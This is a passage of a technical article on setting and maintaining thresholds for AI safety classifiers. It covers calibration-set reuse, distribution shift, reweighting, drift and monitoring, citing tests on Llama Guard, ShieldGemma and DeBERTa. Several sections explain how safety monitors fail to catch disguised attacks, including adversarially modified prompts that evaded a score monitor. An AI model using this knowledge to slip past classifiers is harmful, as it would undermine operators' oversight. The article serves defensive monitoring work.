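The operator can use a smaller calibration set if they retire it the first time a version passes. Until then, the developer has only been told "fail", so there is only one possible sequence of results, and the successive versions can be treated as fixed in advance. A set for up to 20 versions then needs 117 harmful examples instead of 329. If the operator keeps the set until the third pass, it needs 199. Renggli and colleagues' system has a similar option that requires a new test set once the result first changes.

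With 117 examples, though, a version passes only if it catches them all, and a version with a true miss rate of 2% would do that 9% of the time. To give each such version a 90% chance of passing, the operator needs 637 harmful examples and can allow up to 17 misses. This is about twice the 311 needed to test one version, but far fewer than the 6,220 needed to give each of 20 versions its own set of 311.

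Developers can still study the classifier's errors on a retired set and train on it. Renggli and colleagues' system alerts the operator when a set has reached its limit, and the operator can then release it to the developers.

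## When the calibration data differ from the traffic

An error rate measured on public conversations may not hold for an operator's own traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two classifier systems so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. In the first week after deployment, the system with separate classifiers for prompts and replies refused 0.073% of production traffic. The other system, which used a single classifier that reads each reply together with its prompt, refused 0.038%.

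Chance alone is unlikely to explain the larger gap. In a sample of 50,000 conversations, for example, chance would typically move a 0.1% rate by only about 0.014 percentage points. The two systems guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, so they may have received different traffic. Whatever the cause, the systems had the same rate on WildChat but production rates that differed by nearly a factor of two, so an operator can't use a fixed multiplier to convert a WildChat rate into a production rate.

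Both systems refused less than intended, but thresholds can also flag more than intended. Thresholds that flagged 1% of WildChat messages flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Refusing too little is also a problem because it misses harmful exchanges. At a rate of 0.038%, the running example would produce about 380 flags a day when the limit allows about 1,000, and a lower threshold would catch more harmful exchanges.

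The two-stage cascade's 0.036% flag rate, mentioned earlier, is hard to compare with these two figures because Cunningham and colleagues calibrated only its second stage to flag 0.1% of WildChat. The whole cascade would have flagged at most that share, and possibly much less, so the drop to 0.036% combines the effects of the first stage and the different traffic.

A threshold can also fail to transfer when the traffic stays the same but the model changes. Talukder and Haque (2026), in *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, compared six models that decide when an assistant should offer an unrequested hint during a conversation. The threshold that kept false alarms at 2% differed more than threefold between models. Using one model's threshold for another lowered the second model's F1 score, a measure out of 100 that combines precision and recall, by up to 28 points. These models are not safety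 classifiers, but a score of 0.6 may also mean different things for different safety classifiers. The remedy is to rescore labelled examples with the new model and reset the threshold, which requires no correction for traffic.

### What holds without any correction

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability of any one event. The classifier flagging an input is such an event, so if the distance between harmless calibration inputs and harmless traffic is 1%, the false-positive rate can change by up to one percentage point. For example, if 1% of harmless traffic were of a new kind that the classifier always flags, a threshold with a false-positive rate of 0.1% on the calibration distribution could have a rate of nearly 1.1% in traffic, or about 11,000 false alarms a day.

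The bound is useless for a 0.1% miss limit but tolerable for a looser one, such as 5%, which would become 6%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also mentions results showing that ordinary conformal prediction tolerates bounded shifts.

For rare errors, a limit on the density ratio is more informative. The density ratio w(x) is how many times as common an input x is in the traffic as in the calibration data. If no harmless input is more than B times as common in the traffic, the overall false-positive rate there is at most B times the calibration rate, because every false positive is a harmless input.

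Suppose coding questions make up 30% of harmless calibration examples and 60% of harmless traffic, but the distribution of messages within coding questions, and within all other messages, is the same in both. The total variation distance is 30%, so the first bound on the false-positive rate is 30.1%. B is 2, so the second bound is 0.2%. The rate would reach 0.2% if all the false positives were coding questions.

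The operator can allow for B by calibrating to a limit of 0.1%/B. The rank rule then needs at least 5,990 harmless examples for B = 2 and 29,956 for B = 10, compared with 2,995 for B = 1. A value for B is hard to justify, because a kind of message that never appears among 50,000 calibration examples may still be a hundred times as common in traffic as in the source of those examples.

Label shift is easier to deal with because, as noted earlier, it changes neither error rate, only precision, the share of flags that are correct. If the prevalence is π, the miss rate m and the false-positive rate f, then

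precision = π(1 − m) / (π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f)

With m = 5% and f = 0.1%, a million exchanges a day give:

| Harmful exchanges a day | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 999 | 49% |

An operator who limits the two error rates can keep the same threshold in all three cases. An operator who promised reviewers that a tenth of flags would be correct would have to raise the threshold in the first two. Scott (2019) notes more generally, in *A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation*, that label shift doesn't affect Neyman–Pearson criteria because they don't involve the prevalence.

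Pure label shift may be uncommon in safety work, though. If a new jailbreak spreads on social media, harmful exchanges become more frequent and also look different, so the miss rate may change.

### Setting the false-positive rate from unlabelled traffic

When harmful exchanges are rare, an operator who can score current traffic can limit false positives without any of these bounds. The false-positive rate can't exceed the share of all traffic that the classifier flags, divided by 1 − π. At a prevalence π of 0.01%, a classifier that flags at most 0.1% of traffic has a false-positive rate of at most 0.10001%.

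The operator can therefore score 50,000 recent exchanges without labelling them and set the threshold at the 39th-highest score. The rank rule then gives 95% confidence that the classifier will flag at most 0.1% of similar traffic. Because harmful exchanges can take up to 100 of the roughly 1,000 flags allowed each day, the threshold is slightly higher than necessary. An operator who finds, as Anthropic did, that a system refuses only 0.038% of traffic could use the same method to lower the threshold.

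Scott studied this kind of limit, which he calls a controlled discovery rate. He shows that one can learn the rule that catches the largest share of harmful inputs under such a limit from labelled calibration data and unlabelled traffic, without estimating a density ratio. This holds under covariate shift and label shift, and even if the labellers' standards change, provided that inputs keep the same order from least to most likely to be harmful and the calibration data cover everything that occurs in the traffic. But the theorem concerns an ideal ranking, and an actual classifier may rank new kinds of traffic badly while still flagging exactly 0.1% of it.

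The flag rate also doesn't measure misses. If 5% of inputs were harmful, as might happen with spam, limiting the flag rate would be a poor substitute for limiting false positives. In both cases, the operator has to extract more information from the labelled examples.

### Reweighting the calibration examples

Under covariate shift, the old labels are still correct, and the only problem is that the calibration set contains inputs in different proportions from the traffic. Reweighting corrects this by counting each example w(x) times.

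In the coding example, each coding question has weight 0.6/0.3 = 2, and every other message has weight 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. Suppose the operator has 50,000 harmless examples, of which 15,000 are coding questions. At some threshold, the classifier flags 40 coding questions and ten other messages, for an unweighted false positive rate of 0.1%. The weighted count of false positives is 40 × 2 + 10 × 0.57 = 85.7, and the weights of all the examples add up to 50,000. The estimated rate in the new traffic is 0.17%, so the operator has to raise the threshold.

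This estimate carries no guarantee by itself. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) adds one by including the new input in the calculation with its own weight. Let W be the total weight of the harmless calibration examples and W(t) the weight of those that score above t. For a new input x, the threshold is the lowest t for which

(W(t) + w(x)) / (W + w(x)) ≤ α

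If every weight is 1, this becomes the earlier condition for conformal risk control, (false alarms + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α. As before, the guarantee holds on average over calibration sets.

The threshold now depends on the input. With α = 0.1% and W = 50,000, the examples above the threshold can have a total weight of at most 48.0 if the new input is a coding question and 49.4 if it is something else. For an input with a weight of 60, the condition fails even when no calibration example scores above the threshold, because 60/50,060 is more than 0.1%. The classifier would therefore never flag such an input. This keeps false positives within the limit, but attackers could exploit it by using a format that was rare in the calibration data and has since become common.

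The method also assumes that the traffic distribution was fixed independently of the calibration examples. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) highlights this condition, which would not hold if users responded to the threshold.

Reweighting harmful examples works the same way, but the weights are much harder to find. Suppose 80% of the harmful examples are disguised attacks from red-teaming and 20% are direct requests, and the classifier misses 10% of the first kind and 1% of the second. The measured miss rate is 8.2%. If the proportions in real harmful traffic were reversed, the weighted miss rate would be 2.8%, which is within the 5% limit. But the operator can learn little about those proportions from unlabelled traffic when only one exchange in 10,000 is harmful. The operator would have to find and label enough harmful traffic to estimate them, which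 is the work that reweighting was supposed to avoid.

### High-probability guarantees with weights

The running example requires a guarantee that holds for 95% of calibration sets. The operator can get this guarantee by rejection sampling, which keeps each calibration example with probability w(x)/B. The examples kept have the same distribution as the traffic, so the ordinary rank rule applies to them. On average, n/B examples remain. In the coding example, the operator keeps all 15,000 coding questions and about 10,000 of the other 35,000 messages.

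*High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift* (Almeida, Bravo and colleagues, 2025) avoids discarding data by putting the weights directly into the test of each threshold. For the false-positive rate, a harmless example counts as w(x) if it scores above the threshold and as zero if it doesn't. A harmful example counts as αw(x), which makes it neutral. The true false-positive rate is above α exactly when the expected value of these numbers is above α.

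Since the weighted errors are no longer just zeros and ones, the exact binomial calculation doesn't apply. Almeida and colleagues use a test that works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with one unit of money and uses each example in turn to bet that the weighted error rate is below the limit. If the true rate is above the limit, the gambler can't expect to gain, so the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. The operator accepts a threshold if the gambler reaches 20 units when betting on it.

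They tested both methods on a simulated fraud-detection task with a 5% limit on the false-positive rate. They divided data on bank account fraud into three groups by the client's credit risk, made sure the groups differed only by covariate shift, then calibrated on two groups and applied the threshold to the third. Without a correction, the 95th percentile of the false-positive rate over 1,000 calibration samples was about twice the intended level for high-risk clients. For the other two groups, the uncorrected threshold was too cautious. Both corrections kept the rate within the limit, except for an excess of about 0.25 percentage points for medium-risk clients, which the paper attributes to errors in the estimated weights. Direct weighting missed less fraud than rejection sampling.

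Weighting was less reliable in a second task, where the images came in different styles, such as sketches and photographs. It brought the error rate closer to its limit for most styles but did not always bring it within the limit. The right label for an image evidently depended on more than the features used for weighting, so covariate shift did not hold.

Both methods still need many examples when B is large. With B = 20 and a 0.1% limit, rejection sampling needs about 60,000 harmless examples to leave the minimum of 2,995. The betting test also needs about 60,000, even with no false alarms, because a single example could count for as much as 20, so each bet must be small. Calibrating without weights to a limit of 0.1%/20 takes about 60,000 as well. Weights help with larger samples because the operator no longer has to treat every false alarm as if it were 20 times as common in traffic.

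### How much information the weights leave

Reweighting reduces precision, and the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², measures the loss as it did for weighted audits. In the coding example, Σw is 50,000 and Σw² is about 71,400, so the 50,000 examples give about as much precision as 35,000 unweighted ones. Rejection sampling would leave only 25,000, which helps explain why direct weighting did better in the fraud test.

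A larger shift reduces the effective sample size far more. Suppose the chatbot launches in a new country, and a language that made up 1% of harmless calibration examples now makes up half of harmless traffic. The 500 examples in that language each get a weight of 50, and the other 49,500 each get a weight of about 0.5. The effective sample size falls to about 1,980. A fresh sample of 2,995 harmless messages from the new traffic would be more useful than all 50,000 old ones.

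Even an effective sample size of 1,980 may be too optimistic for setting a threshold, because the threshold depends on the few highest-scoring examples. One false alarm in the new language has a weight of 50, which is enough to reach the 0.1% limit by itself (50/50,000). For the same reason, the operator can't substitute the effective sample size for n in the rank rule. The effective sample size can serve as a warning, but the guarantee has to come from a test that accounts for the individual weights.

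### Estimating the density ratio

In these examples, the weights come from counting how common each topic or language is. This works if only those proportions have changed. Tibshirani and colleagues describe the general case, in which a few known variables account for the whole shift and the density ratio of those variables is enough to set the weights. If messages within a language have also changed, the operator needs a density ratio for the text itself.

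A common method is to train a second classifier to tell calibration inputs from traffic inputs, which requires no harm labels. If the two samples are the same size and this classifier gives an input a two-thirds probability of coming from traffic, the estimated ratio is (2/3)/(1/3) = 2. If the sizes differ, the operator multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by the number of calibration inputs and divides by the number of traffic inputs.

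Tibshirani and colleagues showed that weights estimated from unlabelled data could give correct results on a low-dimensional example. Estimating the weights is much harder for text, because a language model represents each input as an embedding of hundreds or thousands of numbers. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) stresses that the guarantee requires knowing the high-dimensional ratio exactly or approximating it well.

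Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested the method on four safety classifiers. It failed on three of them: Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and Text-Moderation. Their embeddings have between 768 and 4,096 numbers. The logistic regression used to distinguish calibration inputs from shifted ones separated them perfectly. It gave every calibration input almost no chance of belonging to the new traffic, so all the estimated ratios were close to zero. The software raised each ratio to a preset minimum of 0.1, which made all the weights equal, so the method made no correction.

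The usual warning sign, a low effective sample size, would not have appeared here. Equal weights give the largest possible effective sample size, in this case all 300 calibration examples. An operator who checked only that number would conclude that the traffic had hardly changed, even though the second classifier had found no overlap between the traffic and the calibration data.

Part of the problem is that the embeddings have so many dimensions. A linear rule with 768 weights and an adjustable threshold has a VC dimension of 769, so it can separate some sets of 500 inputs in every possible way, whether or not the groups differ. Leong checked this by randomly splitting unshifted inputs into groups of 300 and 200. With Text-Moderation's embeddings, the logistic regression assigned 94% of its training inputs to the right group but did no better than chance on held-out ones. Testing the second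 classifier on held-out inputs is a simple safeguard. If it does no better than chance, the operator has no evidence of a shift to correct, and if it separates them perfectly, no reweighting of the calibration data can be trusted.

Leong then compressed the embeddings to 32 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the inputs vary most. The target was 90% coverage, where coverage is the share of inputs whose true label is in the set of labels the method returns. On a shift called "temporal", coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 64 dimensions, the weights collapsed again for ShieldGemma, and with 128 they collapsed for both models.

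These gains are weaker evidence than they look:

- The "temporal" shift was a set of public jailbreak prompts inserted into harmless traffic, not a comparison of earlier and later traffic. Leong did not measure the gain on other shifts.
- Every calibration example was harmless and every shifted one was labelled harmful, so the labels changed along with the inputs. Covariate shift alone doesn't describe that, and reweighting harmless examples can't reveal how harmful ones score.
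- The method may return both labels for an input, which always counts as correct. Leong did not measure how often it did so, and higher coverage may simply mean more undecided cases.
- For Llama Guard, the effective sample size after compression was about 20 out of 300.

The paper is also a preprint by a single author, and its current version lists nineteen corrections to the previous public version. The collapse is better supported than the recovery, because it is visible directly in the weights and doesn't depend on how the examples were labelled.

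The operator can also estimate the ratio on the classifier's score instead of the embedding, much as Almeida and colleagues used their image model's predicted class scores. A one-dimensional ratio is easy to estimate from two histograms. But the operator has to assume that inputs with the same score are equally likely to be harmful in both data sets. A new disguise that gives harmful requests low scores would break that assumption and might barely change the histograms.

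### Inputs unlike any calibration example

Reweighting can make rare calibration examples count for more, but it can't supply missing ones. *JAWS* (2022) states this limit as a formal condition, absolute continuity, which means that anything with zero probability in the calibration distribution must also have zero probability in the traffic. If users start sending requests in a file format absent from the calibration data, reweighting the old examples can't show how the classifier will treat those requests. The operator can decline to rely on the classifier for such inputs, or label some of them.

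Declining to decide is called abstention. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) gives a strict version that works under any change in the inputs. The learner keeps every rule in a chosen family that labels the training examples correctly. It guarantees a prediction only where all these rules agree. If all harmless examples scored below 0.6 and all harmful ones above 0.8, it would guarantee its decisions for scores below 0.6 or above 0.8 and abstain in between.

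In its basic form, this requires some rule in the family to label every possible input correctly. No threshold can do that even for the nine examples at the start, because one harmless input scored higher than three harmful ones. A disguised attack with a score of 0.1 would also get a "harmless" label that is guaranteed but wrong.

A second approach, PQ learning, uses unlabelled traffic to decide where to abstain. The learner produces a classifier and a selector, which accepts or rejects each input. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, limit both the share of traffic that the selector accepts but the classifier gets wrong and the share η of training-like inputs that the selector rejects. They don't limit how much of the new traffic the selector may reject, so it may reject everything if all of that traffic is unfamiliar.

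The algorithm first learns a classifier from the training data, then looks for simple tests, based on low-degree polynomials, that give much larger values on the accepted traffic than on the training data. It rejects the inputs that produce those larger values and repeats the search until no such test remains. Each round removes far more of the traffic than of the training distribution, which keeps the second quantity small. The result resembles the density-ratio bound, but the ratio has to be limited only for those simple tests, not for every possible input.

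The error bound has a term that divides the unavoidable training error by η, which makes the bound unhelpful for rare harms. If the best rule in the family errs on 0.01% of training inputs and the operator allows the selector to reject 1% of familiar ones, that term is at least 1%. In the running example, a classifier that never flags anything has an error rate of only 0.01%. A better algorithm could not fully solve this. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, in some simple cases, either the error or the rejection rate must be at least of the order of the square root of the training error, which is also 1% here. Their efficient algorithms also assume particular training distributions, such as a Gaussian, that don't describe text.

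A chatbot operator also has to decide what to do with the rejected exchanges. If the selector rejects 1% of traffic, sending those exchanges to reviewers would add 10,000 a day to their work, ten times the number of false alarms the limit allows. Blocking them automatically would raise the false-positive rate to about 1%, and letting them through would give attackers a way past the classifier.

Labelling the new inputs often takes less work. If the new file format makes up 1% of traffic, it produces about 10,000 exchanges a day, and the 2,995 harmless examples needed for a separate 0.1% limit arrive within eight hours. Reviewers would need to read only the few with the highest scores. Checking the miss rate is still harder because the operator needs at least 59 harmful examples in the new format and may have to commission red-teamers to produce them.

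## When traffic changes over time

When the mix of inputs drifts, labelled examples become less useful as they age. The operator has to decide how much old data to keep and when to recalibrate.

### How much old data to keep

A short window of recent examples gives a noisy estimate of the error rate, and a long one includes traffic that no longer looks like today's. One way to weigh these problems against each other is to assume that the probability of any event changes by at most Δ from one input to the next. Bartlett (1992) studied learning under this kind of limit in *Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution*.

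The operator measures the error rate of one fixed threshold on the w latest examples. Hoeffding's inequality requires these examples to be independent, but they may come from different distributions. With probability 1 − δ, the measured rate is therefore within √(ln(2/δ)/(2w)) of the average true rate over the window. An example that is i inputs old comes from traffic whose error rate differs from today's by at most iΔ. The average age is about w/2, so staleness adds at most about wΔ/2:

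error ≤ c/√w + wΔ/2, where c = √(ln(2/δ)/2)

The first term falls as w grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best window and its error:

w = (c/Δ)^(2/3) and error = 1.5 c^(2/3) Δ^(1/3)

At 95% confidence, c is 1.36. If Δ is one in a million, the best window has about 12,000 examples. Sampling then contributes 1.2 percentage points of error and staleness contributes 0.6, for a total of about 1.8 points, or 18 times the 0.1% false-positive limit. The total error is proportional to the cube root of Δ, so drift has to be eight times slower to halve it.

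Drift of one in a million per exchange is fast for the running example, since it would allow the traffic to change completely in a day. But Δ limits the change between consecutive labelled examples, which may be far apart. Suppose harmful traffic changes by at most one percentage point a day. Even if reviewers found all 100 harmful exchanges every day, Δ would be one in 10,000 per harmful example. The best window would then be about 570 examples, with an error of 8.5 points, which is too large to check a 5% miss limit.

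The bound is tighter if the window contains no errors. The average rate over the window is then at most ln(1/δ)/w, and the best total becomes √(2 ln(1/δ)Δ). With the same harmful traffic, 245 examples without a miss would be enough to certify a miss rate of 2.4%. With Δ at one in a million, the lowest false positive rate that can be certified is 0.24%, which is still above the limit.

Both growth rates appear in the theory. Bartlett's error bound for learning a rule from correctly labelled examples settles at a level proportional to √Δ. For cases where no rule is perfect, Barve and Long (1996) proved in *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions* that an algorithm can stay within ε of the best rule if the drift is at most of order ε³/d, ignoring a logarithm, where d is the VC dimension. They also proved that drift of at most order ε³/d is necessary, so no algorithm can avoid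 excess error that grows with the cube root of the drift.

### Measuring drift in a more useful way

These bounds count every change in traffic, including changes that don't affect the classifier. If users switch from asking about recipes to asking about holidays, the text changes greatly, but the classifier's scores may hardly change. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012), in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, therefore measure drift by discrepancy, the largest change in expected loss for any rule in the family. The best window still scales as Δ^(−2/3) and the error as Δ^(1/3), but Δ can be much smaller when measured this way.

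When a classifier flags inputs by comparing one score to a threshold, the discrepancy in false-positive rates is the largest difference, across all thresholds, between the fractions of old and new harmless inputs that would be flagged. An operator can estimate it from unlabelled traffic, because almost all of that traffic is harmless.

The result changes much more if we assume relative drift, meaning that no error rate changes by more than a millionth of itself from one input to the next. For a 0.1% rate, the Chernoff bound used earlier for low rates then gives a best window of about 180,000 harmless examples. The error is about 27% of the rate, or 0.03 percentage points, which is more than sixty times smaller than before. A rate can still nearly triple in a day under this assumption, so slow drift doesn't explain the improvement. But the assumption rules out new kinds of harmless message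 that the classifier flags, because a rate of zero can't grow by a percentage. A new file format or a sudden craze for crime fiction could violate it.

### Choosing the window without knowing the drift

An operator rarely knows Δ. In *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, Mazzetto and Upfal (2023) choose the window without estimating Δ. Their algorithm starts with a window of only the latest example. At each step, it compares the error rates measured on the current window, the latest r examples, with those on the latest 2r. If the largest difference is small enough to be due to chance, it doubles the window. Otherwise, it stops at r.

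If doubling the window passes this test, it reduces the sampling error by more than the error that older examples can add. If the test fails, the traffic must have changed substantially within the last 2r examples. Mazzetto and Upfal prove that the resulting error is within a constant factor of the best bound any window could give.

The constants make the guarantee too loose for a 0.1% limit. Even with a million examples and 95% confidence, the algorithm stops only if some measured rate differs by at least about 1.5 percentage points, so a rise in the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1% would not shorten the window. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) estimates the sampling error from the data, which can give a tighter bound. It applies to distributions over separate categories, so an operator could use it to track the mix of languages or topics.

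### Monitoring with labels

An operator can recalibrate when there is evidence that an error rate has risen, instead of on a fixed schedule. Repeating an ordinary test doesn't work, because every repetition is another chance of a false alarm. With independent daily tests that each have a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 79%. Pooling all the data so far doesn't solve this, because if the true error rate is exactly at the limit, an operator who reruns an ordinary test after every label will eventually get a false alarm.

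The betting test described for reweighted data avoids the problem. Here the gambler starts with one unit and bets on each new label that the error rate is above the limit. If the rate is not above the limit, the gambler's expected wealth stays at or below one unit, even with a plan to stop at 20 units, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. This bound, known as Ville's inequality, holds however often the operator checks the results.

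For the 5% miss limit, the gambler could triple their money after each miss and lose about 10.5% of it after each catch, which breaks even on average when the miss rate is exactly 5%. If the rate rises to 15%, the gambler reaches 20 units after roughly 45 harmful examples. If it rises only to 10%, reaching 20 units takes about 150 examples, with bets suited to that smaller rise. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) likewise derives an expected detection delay that is shorter for larger increases in error.

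In the running example, reviewers who label 1,000 random exchanges a day would need well over a year to find 45 harmful ones.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) uses confidence sequences, which are confidence intervals that hold at every sample size simultaneously. The method computes an upper bound on the model's original error rate from held-out data, and updates a lower bound on its current error rate as labels arrive. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. The operator can also compare the current rate with a fixed limit, such as 5%.

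The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, even if the traffic keeps drifting. Labels that arrive late and in batches delay detection but don't increase false alarms. Changes that leave the error rate within the tolerance don't count as harmful, so an alarm about them would be false, and the guarantee covers that case too.

Under drift, however, the method tracks the average error rate since monitoring began. If the miss rate is 5% for 100 days and then 15%, the average takes another 100 days to reach 10%. Podkopaev and Ramdas address this delay by starting a new test at each time step and raising an alarm when any test detects a problem. The guarantee then limits how often false alarms occur on average, rather than the chance of ever having one. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) still uses Podkopaev and Ramdas's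 running average and treats their method as the benchmark.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that ranks each labelled example by how unusual it is compared with the calibration data, then bets on the rank. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. A run of unusually high or low ranks makes the bets win. When a second monitor detects a change in the inputs alone, the method reweights the calibration data and continues. It raises an alarm if the reweighted data still don't match the new examples.

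In tests on three datasets, including medical spending and bike rentals, Prinster and colleagues' method detected harmful changes after an average of 116 to 190 examples. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method took 537 to 803 with the same 1% limit on false alarms. But Prinster and colleagues' method tests for any change that reweighting can't explain, including one that makes the classifier more accurate, so an operator who only wants to know whether misses exceed 5% may prefer the slower method.

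The theory also requires that new data not depend on the order of earlier examples, though it may depend on which examples they were. The paper's first four versions omitted this condition, but Prinster and colleagues say the correction doesn't affect their experiments.

They also test a faster version that limits only how often false alarms occur, with an average of at least 20,000 examples between them. At 1,000 labels a day, that could mean a false alarm every 20 days on average. A monitor that used every exchange in the running example could produce 50 false alarms a day at the same setting, so the operator would need a much stricter setting.

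### Monitoring without labels

Scores are available immediately, so many monitors compare the distribution of recent scores with a reference sample. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2023) instead sets several cut-offs on an image classifier's confidence and checks whether the share of inputs above each one falls below a guaranteed minimum. This method doesn't reread the reference sample for each test, so it runs far faster on large datasets.

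Neither method can reliably detect a change in very rare inputs. Suppose attackers in the running example find a disguise that lowers the score of every harmful exchange from 0.9 to 0.1. The miss rate rises to 100%, but the overall score distribution changes by only 0.01 percentage points. Even if the reference distribution is known exactly, estimating the new one that precisely takes about 184 million exchanges, or six months of traffic. Ordinary changes in harmless messages would hide the effect long before then.

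Leong tested label-free monitoring on safety classifiers in 800 runs, covering every combination of four classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window lengths and 20 random seeds. Each run had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. The shifts included paraphrased harmful prompts, prompts in Singlish (a Singaporean form of English), and public jailbreaks. A KS monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with scores from the start of the run.

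In 86.8% of runs, the monitor raised its first alarm after the shift began and raised none on a separate harmless stream. The other 13.2% failed because of false alarms, not missed shifts, since the monitor raised an alarm in all 800 runs. With a window of 100, the mean delay was 39.7 prompts. Delays ranged from about 24 prompts for one classifier on jailbreaks to 94 for Llama Guard on Singlish.

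These results show that the monitor can detect a sudden increase in unusual prompts. But as in Leong's reweighting test, the prompts that replaced harmless ones were mostly harmful, so the monitor was largely detecting a change in how common harmful prompts were. Leong points out that such a test doesn't measure whether the classifier became less accurate. In one kind of shift, the software had cut off the harmful passage in two thirds of the texts, and the monitor still raised alarms because the harmless text around it was unusual.

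Even a low false alarm rate can also be a problem in production because of the volume of traffic. Depending on the classifier, 2.0% to 9.5% of harmless 500-prompt streams triggered a false alarm. At a million exchanges a day, or 2,000 such streams, a monitor with these settings could raise 40 to 190 false alarms daily.

Mixed traffic made this worse. When Leong combined harmless prompts from several sources, including code and creative writing, one classifier's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the monitor on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

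In a simulation where harmful prompts made up a small, constant share of traffic, the KS monitor detected the change in 80% of runs only when that share was at least 20%. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, could detect a share of 4% after about 930 prompts, but that is still 400 times the prevalence in the running example. CUSUM's reliability on mixed traffic is unclear, because two runs of the same experiment gave false-alarm rates of 6.6% and nearly 100%.

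Leong also tested 22 harmful prompts to which an automated search had added text so that a classifier called DeBERTa scored them as safe. A monitor of DeBERTa's scores missed them in 38 of 40 runs. Comparing two classifiers' scores can help, but only if the attack doesn't fool both. In a larger experiment, Llama Guard's score differed enough from DeBERTa's to raise an alarm on 37 of the 49 prompts that fooled DeBERTa.

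### Spending a label budget after an alarm

An operator can't determine from a label-free alarm whether the classifier has become less accurate, but the alarm can indicate when labels are most useful. *Regime-Conditional Verification* describes a full maintenance scheme of this kind. It adds two small probes that read a safety classifier's internal state, one to estimate the chance that a "safe" verdict is wrong and the other to do so for "unsafe" verdicts. If the estimated chance of error is above 50%, the system reverses the verdict.

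The scheme also counts how often the probes suspect an error. A sustained rise in either count triggers an alarm, and then the scheme takes these steps:

1. The operator labels examples that nobody has used for training or calibration, in the same mixture as the traffic that caused the alarm.
2. The system updates the probes with these labels, leaving the classifier itself unchanged.
3. It tests the update on separate held-out examples, and accepts it if recall and the share of harmless inputs blocked are close enough to their earlier levels.
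4. If the update fails, the operator buys more labels, up to a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, the operator fine-tunes the classifier.

The paper tested the scheme with Llama Guard 3 by gradually adding material from ten harm categories absent from the probes' training data. The monitor detected all ten categories in each of ten runs. In a separate test of the whole process, probe updates restored performance within the label budget in 79 of 100 cases, and in 87 when only the supply of data limited the labelling.

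But the new material typically made up 11.5% of traffic when the first alarm sounded, which would be 115,000 exchanges a day in the running example. According to the paper, the monitor can also miss changes that leave its counts the same. The scheme therefore suits large waves of a new kind of content, such as a jailbreak that spreads quickly, better than a few well-disguised attacks. The operator also needs access to the classifier's internal state, which companies that rent a classifier usually don't have.

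### A recalibration routine for the running example

False positives and misses need different schedules, because the operator can limit false positives using unlabelled scores. A workable routine has four parts:

1. **Reset the threshold every day.** The operator ranks all of the previous day's million scores. Allowing about 890 flags gives 95% confidence that all 365 thresholds in a year would keep the flag rate within 0.1% on traffic like the day before. To allow for the rate rising by up to a tenth from one day to the next, the operator would reduce this to about 800.
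2. **Watch the flag rate.** The operator starts a new betting test every hour and runs each one for a day. A flag doubles the gambler's money, and an unflagged exchange reduces it by about 0.1%. An alarm at 175,200 units keeps the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5%. If the flag rate doubles to 0.2%, the alarm typically sounds within two hours.
3. **Read about 30 flagged exchanges before raising the threshold.** If the extra flags are harmless, only one or two of the 30 will usually be harmful, and the operator can reset the threshold using the latest traffic. If an attack caused them, more than half will be harmful. Raising the threshold would then let the attack through, so the operator should add reviewers instead.
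4. **Test the miss rate every quarter with new harmful examples.** These can come from recent traffic or, with the reservations given earlier, from red-teamers. For 95% confidence in all four tests together, each needs at least 86 harmful examples, and the classifier must catch every one. If it fails, lowering the threshold would exceed the flag limit, so the operator has to improve the classifier or accept more false alarms.

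An operator with a steady supply of labels could instead adjust the threshold after every labelled input, which gives a different kind of guarantee.

Label delay adds to the error in the miss test. If L inputs arrive while reviewers are working, the bound grows by LΔ. More labels can't reduce this term, and the delay doesn't change the best window. Suppose harmful traffic again changes by up to one percentage point a day. If the classifier catches all 100 new harmful examples and the labels are ready in a day, the operator can be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most 3.0% plus one point, or 4.0%. If it catches all 300 examples in a larger set but the labels take two weeks, the bound is 1.0% plus 14 points, or 15%. The operator can certify the 5% limit only with the smaller set, because its labels arrive sooner.

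## When users can learn which inputs were sampled

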